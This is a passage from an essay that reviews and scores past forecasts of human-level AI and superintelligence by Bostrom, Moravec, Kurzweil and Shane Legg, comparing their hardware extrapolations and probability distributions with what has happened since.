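Bostrom also had a good answer to the worry behind Murphy's Counterpoint. The critic Jerry Ravetz argued that anyone familiar with malfunctioning computer systems would stop fantasising about ever-smarter machines. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that this applied mainly to traditional AI, which tends to fail completely when something goes slightly wrong. The brain works reliably with unreliable parts, and AI modelled on it might do the same.

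His last premise is that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Two of his reasons apply to current systems. Developers can copy a trained network, with all its skills, at almost no cost, and investment has risen sharply as the systems have become more useful. By 2000, however, he was less sure about the most important reason, that AIs would design better AIs. He warned that the work might get harder once researchers had made the easy improvements, and saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

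No one can score this premise until people agree on whether and when AI reached human level. If Chen and his co-authors are right that it already has, the step to superintelligence is under way; otherwise it hasn't started.

### What the postscripts add

Bostrom added four postscripts to the paper over ten years, and they show a growing gap between hardware and software progress. In October 1998 he reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a machine for 2000 that could perform 10¹³ operations a second, in line with the trend or slightly ahead of it. In August 2000 he wrote that hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected. IBM was planning Blue Gene, a computer that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005.

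By October 2005 the fastest machine, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the speed Bostrom had expected from IBM's project but more than Moravec's estimate for the brain. In the same postscript, Bostrom noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. If Moravec's low estimate was right, supercomputers already had enough raw power for a human-level mind, but nobody knew how to program one.

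In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom again reports no major breakthrough. He also gives the paper's only probability, less than 50% for superintelligence by 2033.

### Is a "case" a forecast?

Bostrom pointed out in 2008 that someone can outline the case for expecting superintelligence by 2033 and still think it unlikely. The famous line in his abstract is therefore not a forecast by itself, and no one can score it as one.

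Readers in 1998 had some excuse for treating it as a forecast. The title asks how long superintelligence will take, the abstract gives only one period, and Bostrom didn't explain his choice of word until ten years later. Parts of the paper are also clearly forecasts. He wrote that hardware equal to the brain would "likely" exist by the end of the century's first quarter, and he tentatively dated the neuroscience. A grader can count the hardware forecast as right and the neuroscience date as wrong.

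The 2008 probability is also a forecast, but "less than 50%" is vague because it could mean 40% or 5%. If he meant 40%, he will score −0.51 if 2033 ends without superintelligence and −0.92 if it has arrived. If he meant 5%, the scores will be −0.05 and −3.00. A grader can be certain only that he leaned towards "not by 2033" and that he will do better than a coin toss if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then.

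He was equally careful in his reply to critics, where he claimed only that people should give "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, or by about 2050. He mainly wanted people to take the possibility seriously, which didn't require a date to be more likely than not.

### What each window still needs

Vinge's forecast has four years left. In 2010 he described the event as the creation of beings "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI would therefore have to overtake people at kinds of judgement where it is still weak, such as designing useful evaluations. It wouldn't need to do physical work. His dates are for the creation of the intelligence, not its effects, so a system that existed only inside one company's data centre by 2030 would count even if the world hadn't changed.

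Bostrom's window has seven years left. Even if AI has already reached human level, faster hardware alone won't meet his full definition of superintelligence, which requires more than speed. At one doubling every two years, a human-level AI would think about eleven times faster by the end of 2033, which would make it only a "weak" superintelligence. For his forecast to come true, the systems themselves have to improve a great deal, though not necessarily in the way he expected.

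Current forecasters disagree about whether either window is long enough. The members of the AI Futures Project would give Vinge's forecast a good chance of being right, while the median expert on the LEAP panel would expect both windows to end before the predicted AI arrives.

An AI could also satisfy one forecast but not the other. An AI slightly better than everyone at everything would satisfy Vinge's 2010 wording, but it wouldn't be "much smarter" than the best people, as Bostrom requires. An AI far ahead of people in nearly every field but worse in one or two could count as superintelligence for Bostrom, who asked only for "practically every field", but it wouldn't satisfy Vinge's wording.

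## Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates from computer hardware

Members of the AI risk community took numbers from Moravec and Kurzweil, though neither man belonged to it. Vinge and Bostrom both used Moravec's estimates, and Bostrom told the Extropians list about Moravec's new paper on computers and the brain in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (Bostrom, 1998). Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with his books. Moravec and Kurzweil both dated human-level AI by estimating the brain's computing power and projecting when cheap computers would match it. Anyone who used their numbers also accepted their assumption that this moment matters.

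### From the retina to a date

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose the retina because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

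Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), his figure was 10¹³, which he got by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's.

The later figure allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Bostrom made the same assumption for the lower of his two figures.

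Moravec then projected the price of computing. In 1988 he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach that speed by 2030. He cared more about the second date. In 1998 he wrote that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

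Moravec settled on the 2020s, but the date depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. By his account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In 1998, a typical AI program could use about 500 million instructions a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ instructions a second takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end in about 2016 at the fastest of those rates, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest.

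His first dates had been much earlier. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million chips and match the brain in about ten years.

| When | Brain estimate (operations a second) | Machine | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with Apollo-scale funding | About 1984 | Nobody funded it |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with a weapons laboratory's effort | Late 1990s | Correct |
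| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Correct, by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | Correct, years early |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 | Roughly correct, in 2025 |

These hardware forecasts were very accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card with about the same computing power for $699. Its top consumer card of 2025 reached 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2,000, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money.

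The graphics card figures overstate how much computing power a dollar buys, because the prices leave out the rest of the computer and the speeds are theoretical maximums for simple arithmetic done in parallel. Moravec had seen how far a real program can fall short of such a maximum. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 million instructions a second, twice the speed of his desktop computer. Neural networks, however, suit parallel hardware far better than his program did.

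### How far a wrong brain estimate moves the date

Moravec's critics questioned the retina as a starting point. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a published exchange between Moravec and several readers, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and unusually regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He made his own rough estimate from the cortex's columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons that act as a unit. If there are about 10⁸ columns and each is linked to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

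Moravec replied that counting signals measures "the fuss in doing it" rather than how much useful computation results. He conceded that the retina might be more or less efficient than other brain tissue, so his figure could be too high or too low.

The main attraction of hardware extrapolation is that even a poor estimate of the brain's computing power gives a roughly correct date, provided that matching the brain is the right target. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the date by only ten years.

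Moravec tried to confirm his estimate of the brain's computing power with chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one-thirtieth of that power, at least for chess. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the comparison confirms very little. Programs on ordinary computers later became far stronger than Deep Blue, which shows that better software can greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given skill.

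### What Moravec predicted about AI itself

Moravec predicted both human-level AI and the hardware for it, but for different dates. He gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with enough power, but people often cite it as his date for human-level AI. Commentators disagree about whether he predicted the AI or only the hardware.

*Mind Children* puts the machines themselves much later. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its prediction that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by 2038. The book also mentions "human equivalence" in forty years, which its publisher's description presents as a forecast about machine intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who revisited the book in 2021, took the forty years to mean a personal computer's computing power, and the fifty years to mean the time by which machines would surpass people in every important way. His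 reading fits the dates better, because forty years from 1988 is 2028, close to the date for the $1,000 computer.

In the 1998 paper's abstract, Moravec predicted only the hardware, but he clearly expected intelligence to follow. A chapter of his book from that year, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), opens with the claim that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. In the exchange with his critics, he mentioned "AI around 2020" in passing. The following year, in *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a more considered date, expecting robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

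Moravec's passing remark about 2020 was wrong. The dates he argued for, 2038 and 2040, are still more than ten years away, and both refer to robots that can move around and use their hands, abilities that many current definitions of human-level AI don't require.

He also predicted the order in which machines would overtake people. He imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks, which he expected the flood to cover by about 2048. As he expected, machines have overtaken people at proving theorems, and robots' hands are still clumsy. But conversation came sooner than his order implies. A machine passed a Turing test in 2025, before robots could reliably tidy a house.

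### Is computing power what holds AI back?

Moravec expected software to keep up with hardware because he thought a lack of computing power had held AI back for thirty years. He pointed out that AI researchers had worked with about one million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, even though computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. As prices fell, the researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When their computing power started to grow in the 1990s, programs could soon read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

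Hanson thought Moravec had picked convenient examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because progress in those fields seemed to depend on computing power. They chose problems that seemed to depend on knowledge instead, and blamed their slow progress on the huge number of facts that somebody would have to enter. Hanson doubted that faster computers would help with that. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that could make logical inferences very quickly, but had achieved little.

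Moravec answered that most human knowledge is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous memory. He was largely right. Large language models absorbed much of that knowledge from text, without anyone entering the facts by hand, and training them took vast amounts of computing power. But training also depended on the supply of text, which Moravec's calculation left out.

Hanson also asked whether Moravec's argument implied firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have an ordinary workstation, the price of computing halves every year, and AI becomes possible in year 20. If half the researchers lose their jobs and the savings double everyone else's computing power, AI becomes possible in year 19. If only ten remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, it becomes possible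 in year 14, but ten people probably couldn't make the necessary discoveries by then. He concluded that spending more would save little time when prices fall this fast, and that he was happy to wait.

He didn't foresee that companies would spend billions of dollars on computers for AI. That spending made the necessary computing power available years before it was cheap, and partly made up for computing prices falling more slowly than before.

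Moravec's prediction of how the machines would learn was much better. He described large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, that would process big training sets and condense the results into settings that could be copied into every robot. Developers now do much the same when they train a neural network once on a huge cluster of computers and then run copies on smaller machines. Yet he thought neural networks were a poor choice for robots.

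### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil reasoned the same way but used a larger figure for the brain's computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* he considered estimates like Moravec's but chose 10¹⁶ operations a second to be cautious. For the software, he relied on rapid improvements in brain scanning, which he argued would give researchers working models of all the brain's regions by the late 2020s. With both the hardware and the models, he expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029.

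Kurzweil's hardware dates were less accurate than Moravec's. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the brain in 2019, which he then estimated would take 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. In 2019 that sum, adjusted for inflation, bought about five of the best consumer graphics cards. Together they could perform about 7 × 10¹³ operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, some 300 times too few. The brain models he expected haven't arrived either, so if a machine reaches human level by 2029, as he predicted, it will have done so by a different route.

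Kurzweil's singularity date of 2045 comes from a much longer extrapolation. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by then, so a year's spending of a trillion dollars would add 10³⁵. That is a billion times the computing power of the whole human race, taken as ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He judged that this would be enough to transform civilisation, but he gave no reason why the threshold is a billion times rather than a thousand times, which his curve would reach years earlier.

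The hardware for 2045 also looks unlikely to arrive in time. Getting from Nvidia's 2025 card to 10²⁶ operations for $1,000 would take about 41 doublings in twenty years, or one every six months. Computing power per dollar doubled less than twice between the 2017 and 2025 cards, although it grew faster for the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. A singularity in 2045 is still possible, but it would have to come from better software or much greater spending.

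### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor each bet $10,000, for charity, on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor bet that none would. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on an exam, but he thought human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and life experience, which a machine could not learn about from reading.

Under the rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per interview. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from most to least human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

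GPT-4.5's success in 2025 doesn't settle the bet, because those conversations lasted five minutes at most. It does undermine Kapor's reasoning, since a system trained mainly on text convinced people that it had lived a human life. In the bet's two-hour conversations, the machine would have to keep its story consistent and hide how much it knows, and the judges would have much more time to test it. Kurzweil has three years left and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, but he also needs somebody to organise the test.

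### Kurzweil's record on shorter-range predictions

Kurzweil's supporters often defend his long-range dates by citing his accuracy, which he puts at 86%. The figure comes from his own 2010 review of 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they came true within a year or two.

Other people have given Kurzweil's predictions much lower grades. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. In his 2013 results, 42% of the volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true", and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong thought this was quite good for predictions made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 of the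 book's predictions for 2019, and more than half of the 34 volunteers' assessments were outright "false". An article repeating the 86% claim had cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as support, but a separate check of that list found only 7% of the predictions accurate.

The graders used different lists and standards, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Armstrong's design is the most convincing because he covered a whole set of predictions and didn't rely on one person's judgement. The gap between his first result and Kurzweil's 86% is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

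Kurzweil's forecast of human lifespans was wrong because he rounded up a modest trend and assumed it was exponential. In a 2001 essay, he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. The real increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it showed no sign of accelerating. This error is a good reason to distrust his 2045 forecast, which requires an exponential trend to continue for decades. It matters less for his 2029 forecast, which now depends mostly on what AI companies do in the next three years.

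### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued against using comparisons with the brain to predict when AI will arrive. In an imagined conversation set in 1988, Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010, and Yudkowsky explains why the reasoning would be bad even if the date turned out to be right.

He argued that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first and almost no information about the other two. On this view, researchers who understood intelligence well could build a human-level mind with less computing power than the brain uses, while those who understood little might need vastly more, so nothing special has to happen when computers match the brain's computing power.

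He illustrated the problem with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra considered several amounts of computation that might be enough to train a transformative AI, such as the amount a brain performs in a lifetime, the amount needed to train a neural network the size of the brain, and the amount evolution used to produce us. She then projected when developers could afford each one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner than she did.

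### The replies, and what neural networks have shown

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had treated Moravec unfairly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, traced the supposed 2010 prediction to the sentence about the price of supercomputers, and read Moravec as expecting transformative AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have moved his date after ten years had passed. But in both 1988 and 1998, Moravec gave 2030 as the date when a personal computer would match the brain. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold in between, and a faster fall in computing prices offset the increase.

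Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on AI forecasting, gave the fullest defence of Moravec's methods. He argued that computing power was the most important input to track because it had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem". AI was years behind Moravec's schedule, but the boom was happening at roughly the scale of computing that Moravec had expected.

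Moravec's numbers support Shulman on this. A factory computer a thousand times as powerful as the brain, which Moravec put at 10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. The computation used to train the first widely useful language models was therefore within about a factor of ten of what Moravec's description implies, which is close for a description written in 1998.

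The same numbers also support Yudkowsky. A brain running at 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in its first thirty years. Training GPT-3 took three times as many operations and training GPT-4 about 200 times as many, yet neither model was as generally capable as an educated adult. The writer gwern argued in the discussion that Moravec had treated hardware only as a precondition and expected the serious research to follow once it was cheap. That is a fair reading of the 1998 paper, but it doesn't establish when AI itself would arrive.

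Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected to Shulman that no faster computer could make a chatbot like ELIZA compete with GPT-3, so algorithms must matter a great deal. Mark Xu, another participant, replied that every algorithm improves with more computing power up to a point and then stalls, and that new algorithms mostly raise that point.

Christiano used chess to compare the importance of hardware and software. With modern software, a program could win the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the computing power the winner used. Modern hardware cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware looks more important for reaching the 1995 standard. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs could hardly get there on any computer.

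Neural networks have made computing power look more important than most people expected in 1998. Developers found that a network's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as they increase its size, data and training. This is good evidence for Moravec's claim that hardware determines the pace of AI progress, but it doesn't show how low the errors have to go before a network can do everything a person can.

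Cotra's report shows how much that gap matters. According to Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), her premises about scaling were impressively accurate, but her date was about twenty years too late. A 2023 revision that allowed for AI speeding up its own development moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers even that rather late.

Much of the error came from underestimating progress in software. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that, for language models, it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, the slower rate reduces the computing power needed by a factor of about four, and the faster rate by a factor of about 180. Cotra got this trend more wrong than any other, and Yudkowsky had warned that nobody could reliably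 graph progress in algorithms.

Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but dropped its comparisons with biology. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, he replaced them with his own estimates of how much computing power human-level AI needs. The post calls estimating this the hard part of the problem.

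## Shane Legg's distribution centred on the late 2020s

Like Kurzweil, Legg looked at the growth of computing power and expected human-level AI in the 2020s. He also published how much probability he gave to different years, which Kurzweil did not, so his forecast can be scored with far less guesswork. But he published it three times in two years, and one version doesn't match the other two.

### Three versions

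By December 2009 Legg had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025 for about ten years. That month, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he tried for the first time to put his beliefs into numbers. In mid-2011 Kruel asked him, for his interview series, by which years he would give human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. In December 2011 he wrote on his blog that his prediction was unchanged, and repeated the mean and mode from 2009.

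| | December 2009 | Mid-2011 interview | December 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year | 2025 | Not stated | 2025 |
| Mean | 2028 | Not stated | 2028 |
| Even chance by | Not stated | 2028 | Not stated |
| Spread | 90% between 2018 and 2036 | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 | Log-normal, no range given |
| Condition | None stated | No wars or disasters, and favourable politics and economics | Nothing "crazy", such as a nuclear war |

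People usually report the forecast as "50% by 2028". A 2023 profile in TIME does so and correctly cites the interview. In the blog posts, however, 2028 is the mean of a distribution with a long late tail, so more than half the probability comes before 2028.

The versions differ much more at the edges. The interview leaves a 10% chance that human-level AI comes after 2050, while the distribution in the blog posts leaves less than 1%, so Legg held two incompatible forecasts in the same year. The interview forecast was conditional on everything going well, but that should make late dates less likely, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps Legg answered Kruel's email quickly, or a question about 90% certainty made him think harder about delays.

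### Working out the log-normal

A waiting time is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has centre m and standard deviation σ, the most likely waiting time (the mode) is e^(m − σ²), the median is e^m and the mean is e^(m + σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode removes m and leaves e^(3σ²/2), so the mean and mode that Legg gave are enough to determine the whole distribution.

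Counting from the start of 2010, the mode of 2025 is 15 years away and the mean of 2028 is 18 years away. That gives σ² = (2/3) × ln(18/15), or 0.12, so σ is about 0.35. The median is 18 × e^(−0.06), or 16.9 years, which falls in December 2026.

On this reading, Legg thought in 2009 that human-level AI was as likely to arrive before this month as after it. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, his forecast will have a log score of −0.70, about the same as a forecast of 50%.

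Legg gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, which he probably calculated by collecting the most probable years until they added up to 90%. For this distribution, that method gives a range from early 2018 to mid-2037. Another common method, cutting 5% of the probability from each end, gives mid-2019 to early 2040. This second range begins and ends later because the distribution has a long late tail. In his review at the end of 2010, Legg described the 2009 distribution as log-normal.

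The result depends a little on what "2025" and "2028" mean, since each could refer to the start, middle or end of the year.

| Reading | Median | Share of probability used up by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blog, start of each year, counted from 2010 | December 2026 | 50% |
| Blog, middle of each year | Mid-2027 | 47% |
| Blog, end of each year | December 2027 | 44% |
| Blog, start of each year, counted from 2012 | December 2026 | 50% |
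| Interview, "by" meaning the start of the year | Start of 2028 | 46% |
| Interview, "by" meaning the end of the year | End of 2028 | 42% |

The interview rows assume that the probability rises linearly between the years Legg named. All the readings give an answer close to a half, so it is safe to say that his forecast is about halfway through. The choice between the blog and the interview matters more for what the forecast predicts next. The table below uses the first blog reading and the last interview reading.

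| Outcome | Blog's probability | Blog's score | Interview's probability | Interview's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet by the end of 2026 | 50% | −0.70 | 58% | −0.54 |
| Arrives in 2028 | 6.0% | −2.8 | 4.0% | −3.2 |
| Arrives in 2040 | 0.9% | −4.7 | 1.8% | −4.0 |
| Not yet by the end of 2050 | 0.6% | −5.2 | 10% | −2.3 |

The blog version does better if human-level AI comes soon and much worse if it takes until the middle of the century. It does better still if Chen and his co-authors are right that human-level AI is already here. It gave 2025 and 2026 about 7% each, more than three times the 2% a year that an even spread over the fifty years from 2010 would give.

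### Hardware, and hints from the brain

Legg's reasoning about hardware was a simpler version of Moravec's. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computer over fifty years, added two machines already under construction, and extended the line, but he didn't try to find the year in which computers would match the brain. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster computers would help them do that too, because they could test more ideas and use less efficient algorithms.

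One reader objected that the brain runs on about 30 watts and that computers seemed to be on the wrong path. Legg replied that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its speed, so a chip with a tenth of the speed and a hundred times as many cores does far more work for the same energy, if the work can be split up. He pointed out that graphics chips were moving in this direction. Developers later trained nearly all large neural networks on chips of this kind.

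He looked to neuroscience for the algorithms, particularly to how the brain learns from reward. In temporal difference learning, a method from computer science, a program predicts how much reward is coming, then adjusts that prediction if what happens next is better or worse than predicted. Neuroscientists had found signs that the brain's dopamine system works similarly. They had also found that the brain sometimes plans with a model of the world and sometimes acts from habit, and that it rewards itself for finding useful information.

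Legg called these findings "hints". Many people had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general AI. He argued that if the brain used it, at least one working design did too. Each further hint would rule out more designs, shrinking the remaining search space exponentially.

Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the "really tough nut". He doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years, and expected machine learning to supply a substitute.

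Fourteen years later, he explained the forecast differently. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him around 2001 that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use both would become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and find them. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that "big things" would start then.

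This is a very good description of how large language models came about, but in the 2009 post Legg doesn't mention the growth of data and writes a great deal about dopamine. He may well have believed both, since a forecaster doesn't write down every reason. Still, an explanation given after the event is weaker evidence of good reasoning than one given before it. His memory of the date had also shifted slightly. TIME reports him as saying that more than two decades earlier he had predicted an even chance by 2028, whereas in 2009 he wrote that his prediction throughout the previous decade had been 2025.

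### Shulman's objection

In the first comment on the 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who later defended Moravec's methods, questioned Legg's confidence in putting 90% probability on a window of about eighteen years. He said that other people with similar intelligence and knowledge of AI and neuroscience didn't seem to cluster around those dates, so Legg needed "a good explanation of why others are coming to different conclusions".

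Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about using it to design general AI and also thought about the growth of computing power. The handful he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that the sample was probably biased, both by whom he asked and by who chooses to study all three subjects.

As a counterexample, Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT professor with strong expertise in both fields, who disagreed "very strongly". "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He thought that Tenenbaum's own field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much with general AI, because the work he had seen was shaky and speculative. When Shulman asked how much of it he had read, Legg said he had not read a lot.

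Shulman made the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg argued that the people who disagreed with him lacked the relevant knowledge, but he had decided which knowledge was relevant. The neuroscience he thought they were missing turned out to matter little. Another reader had gone through a fair number of neuroscience papers without finding anything distinctly useful for general AI, and told Legg so at the time.

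The 2011 interview also supports Shulman. Legg's answers implied a roughly 55% to 65% chance of human-level AI arriving between 2018 and 2036. He didn't say he had changed his mind, and he returned to the narrower distribution that December, but he gave this period about a third less probability when asked for the numbers in a different way.

Expert disagreement also turned out to be a poor guide. In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field would roll their eyes at the idea of general AI and walk away. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both men changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. Shulman's argument was about how much confidence Legg could justify in 2009, so later events can't refute it. But they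 do suggest that simply averaging Legg's view with the field's would have produced a forecast that was too late.

### The side predictions

Legg also made many smaller predictions, several with deadlines that have passed. Some come from a talk he gave in London on Halloween 2009, which Wood (2009) describes in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Result |
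|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ operations a second | 2009 | 2020 | About two years late |
| Fastest supercomputer reaches 10²⁰ | 2009 | Before 2030 | Open, unlikely on the standard measure |
| Desktop computers with 10¹⁵ widely available | 2009 | Early 2020s | Wrong in ordinary arithmetic |
| Learned models fill the role of the cortex | 2009 | About 2019 | Partly right, and late |
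| Researchers understand reward learning in the brain fairly well | 2009 | Early 2020s | Doubtful |
| No practical theory of how to make advanced AI safe | 2009 | Early 2020s | Right |
| "Impressive proto-AGI" | 2011 | End of 2019 | Late by at least two years |
| Researchers solve the problem of making powerful AI safe (70%) | 2023 | 2028 | Open |

The supercomputer forecasts are the easiest to check because he based them on LINPACK, the test the TOP500 list uses to rank computers by how fast they solve a large set of equations. The fastest machine at the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That was a little under half of what he had predicted, a small miss for a forecast of roughly a five-hundredfold increase. The American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022.

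The next step looks much harder. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸, about four times Fugaku's speed four years earlier. If the record keeps doubling every two years, it will pass 10²⁰ in about 2036. However, LINPACK requires much more precise arithmetic than neural networks need. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, such as the one Elon Musk's xAI assembled in 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations a second in the less precise arithmetic used for training. Legg's forecast is therefore likely to fail by the measure he chose, although the computing power he thought "just plain nuts" already exists for training neural networks.

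His prediction about the cortex is harder to judge. He expected "hierarchical temporal generative models", many-layered networks that learn how sequences unfold and can produce new ones. Language models fit that description well, but he expected these networks to grow out of deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, none of which led to today's systems. A model of the right kind did exist by his deadline at the end of 2019, but it was far too weak for the job he had in mind. GPT-2, the best-known public language model at the time, could write only a few coherent paragraphs.

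Legg's proto-AGI prediction was more specific. He described a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve a range of simple problems it hadn't seen before. By the end of 2019 separate networks could do each of these things, but nobody had combined them in one system. The usual candidate for such a system is Gato, a single network DeepMind published in 2022 that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

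Gato came more than two years late and couldn't process sound, so it doesn't fully qualify under Legg's own list. Its defenders argue, perhaps correctly, that a determined team could have built something similar in 2019, but Legg predicted that he would "see" such a system, not just that one would be possible. By 2019 he had helped run one of the world's best-funded AI laboratories for years, so he was in a better position than almost anyone to pursue that possibility.

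Kruel had also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and actions, and carry its understanding from one game to another. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 outscored a human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, but it had to learn each game separately. Gato played many games with one network, after training on recordings of other programs that had already mastered them. Neither clearly meets Legg's milestone. Language models meanwhile became far more general than either without learning from games, so progress took a different route from the one Legg's milestone described.

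The last slide of the Halloween talk was about safety. Legg imagined that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like designs, and that some would get access to the largest supercomputers before anyone had a practical theory of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes. He thought superintelligence might then appear suddenly. The groups and supercomputers arrived roughly when he expected, and there was still no practical theory of Friendly AI, but the designs weren't brain-like and superintelligence did not appear.

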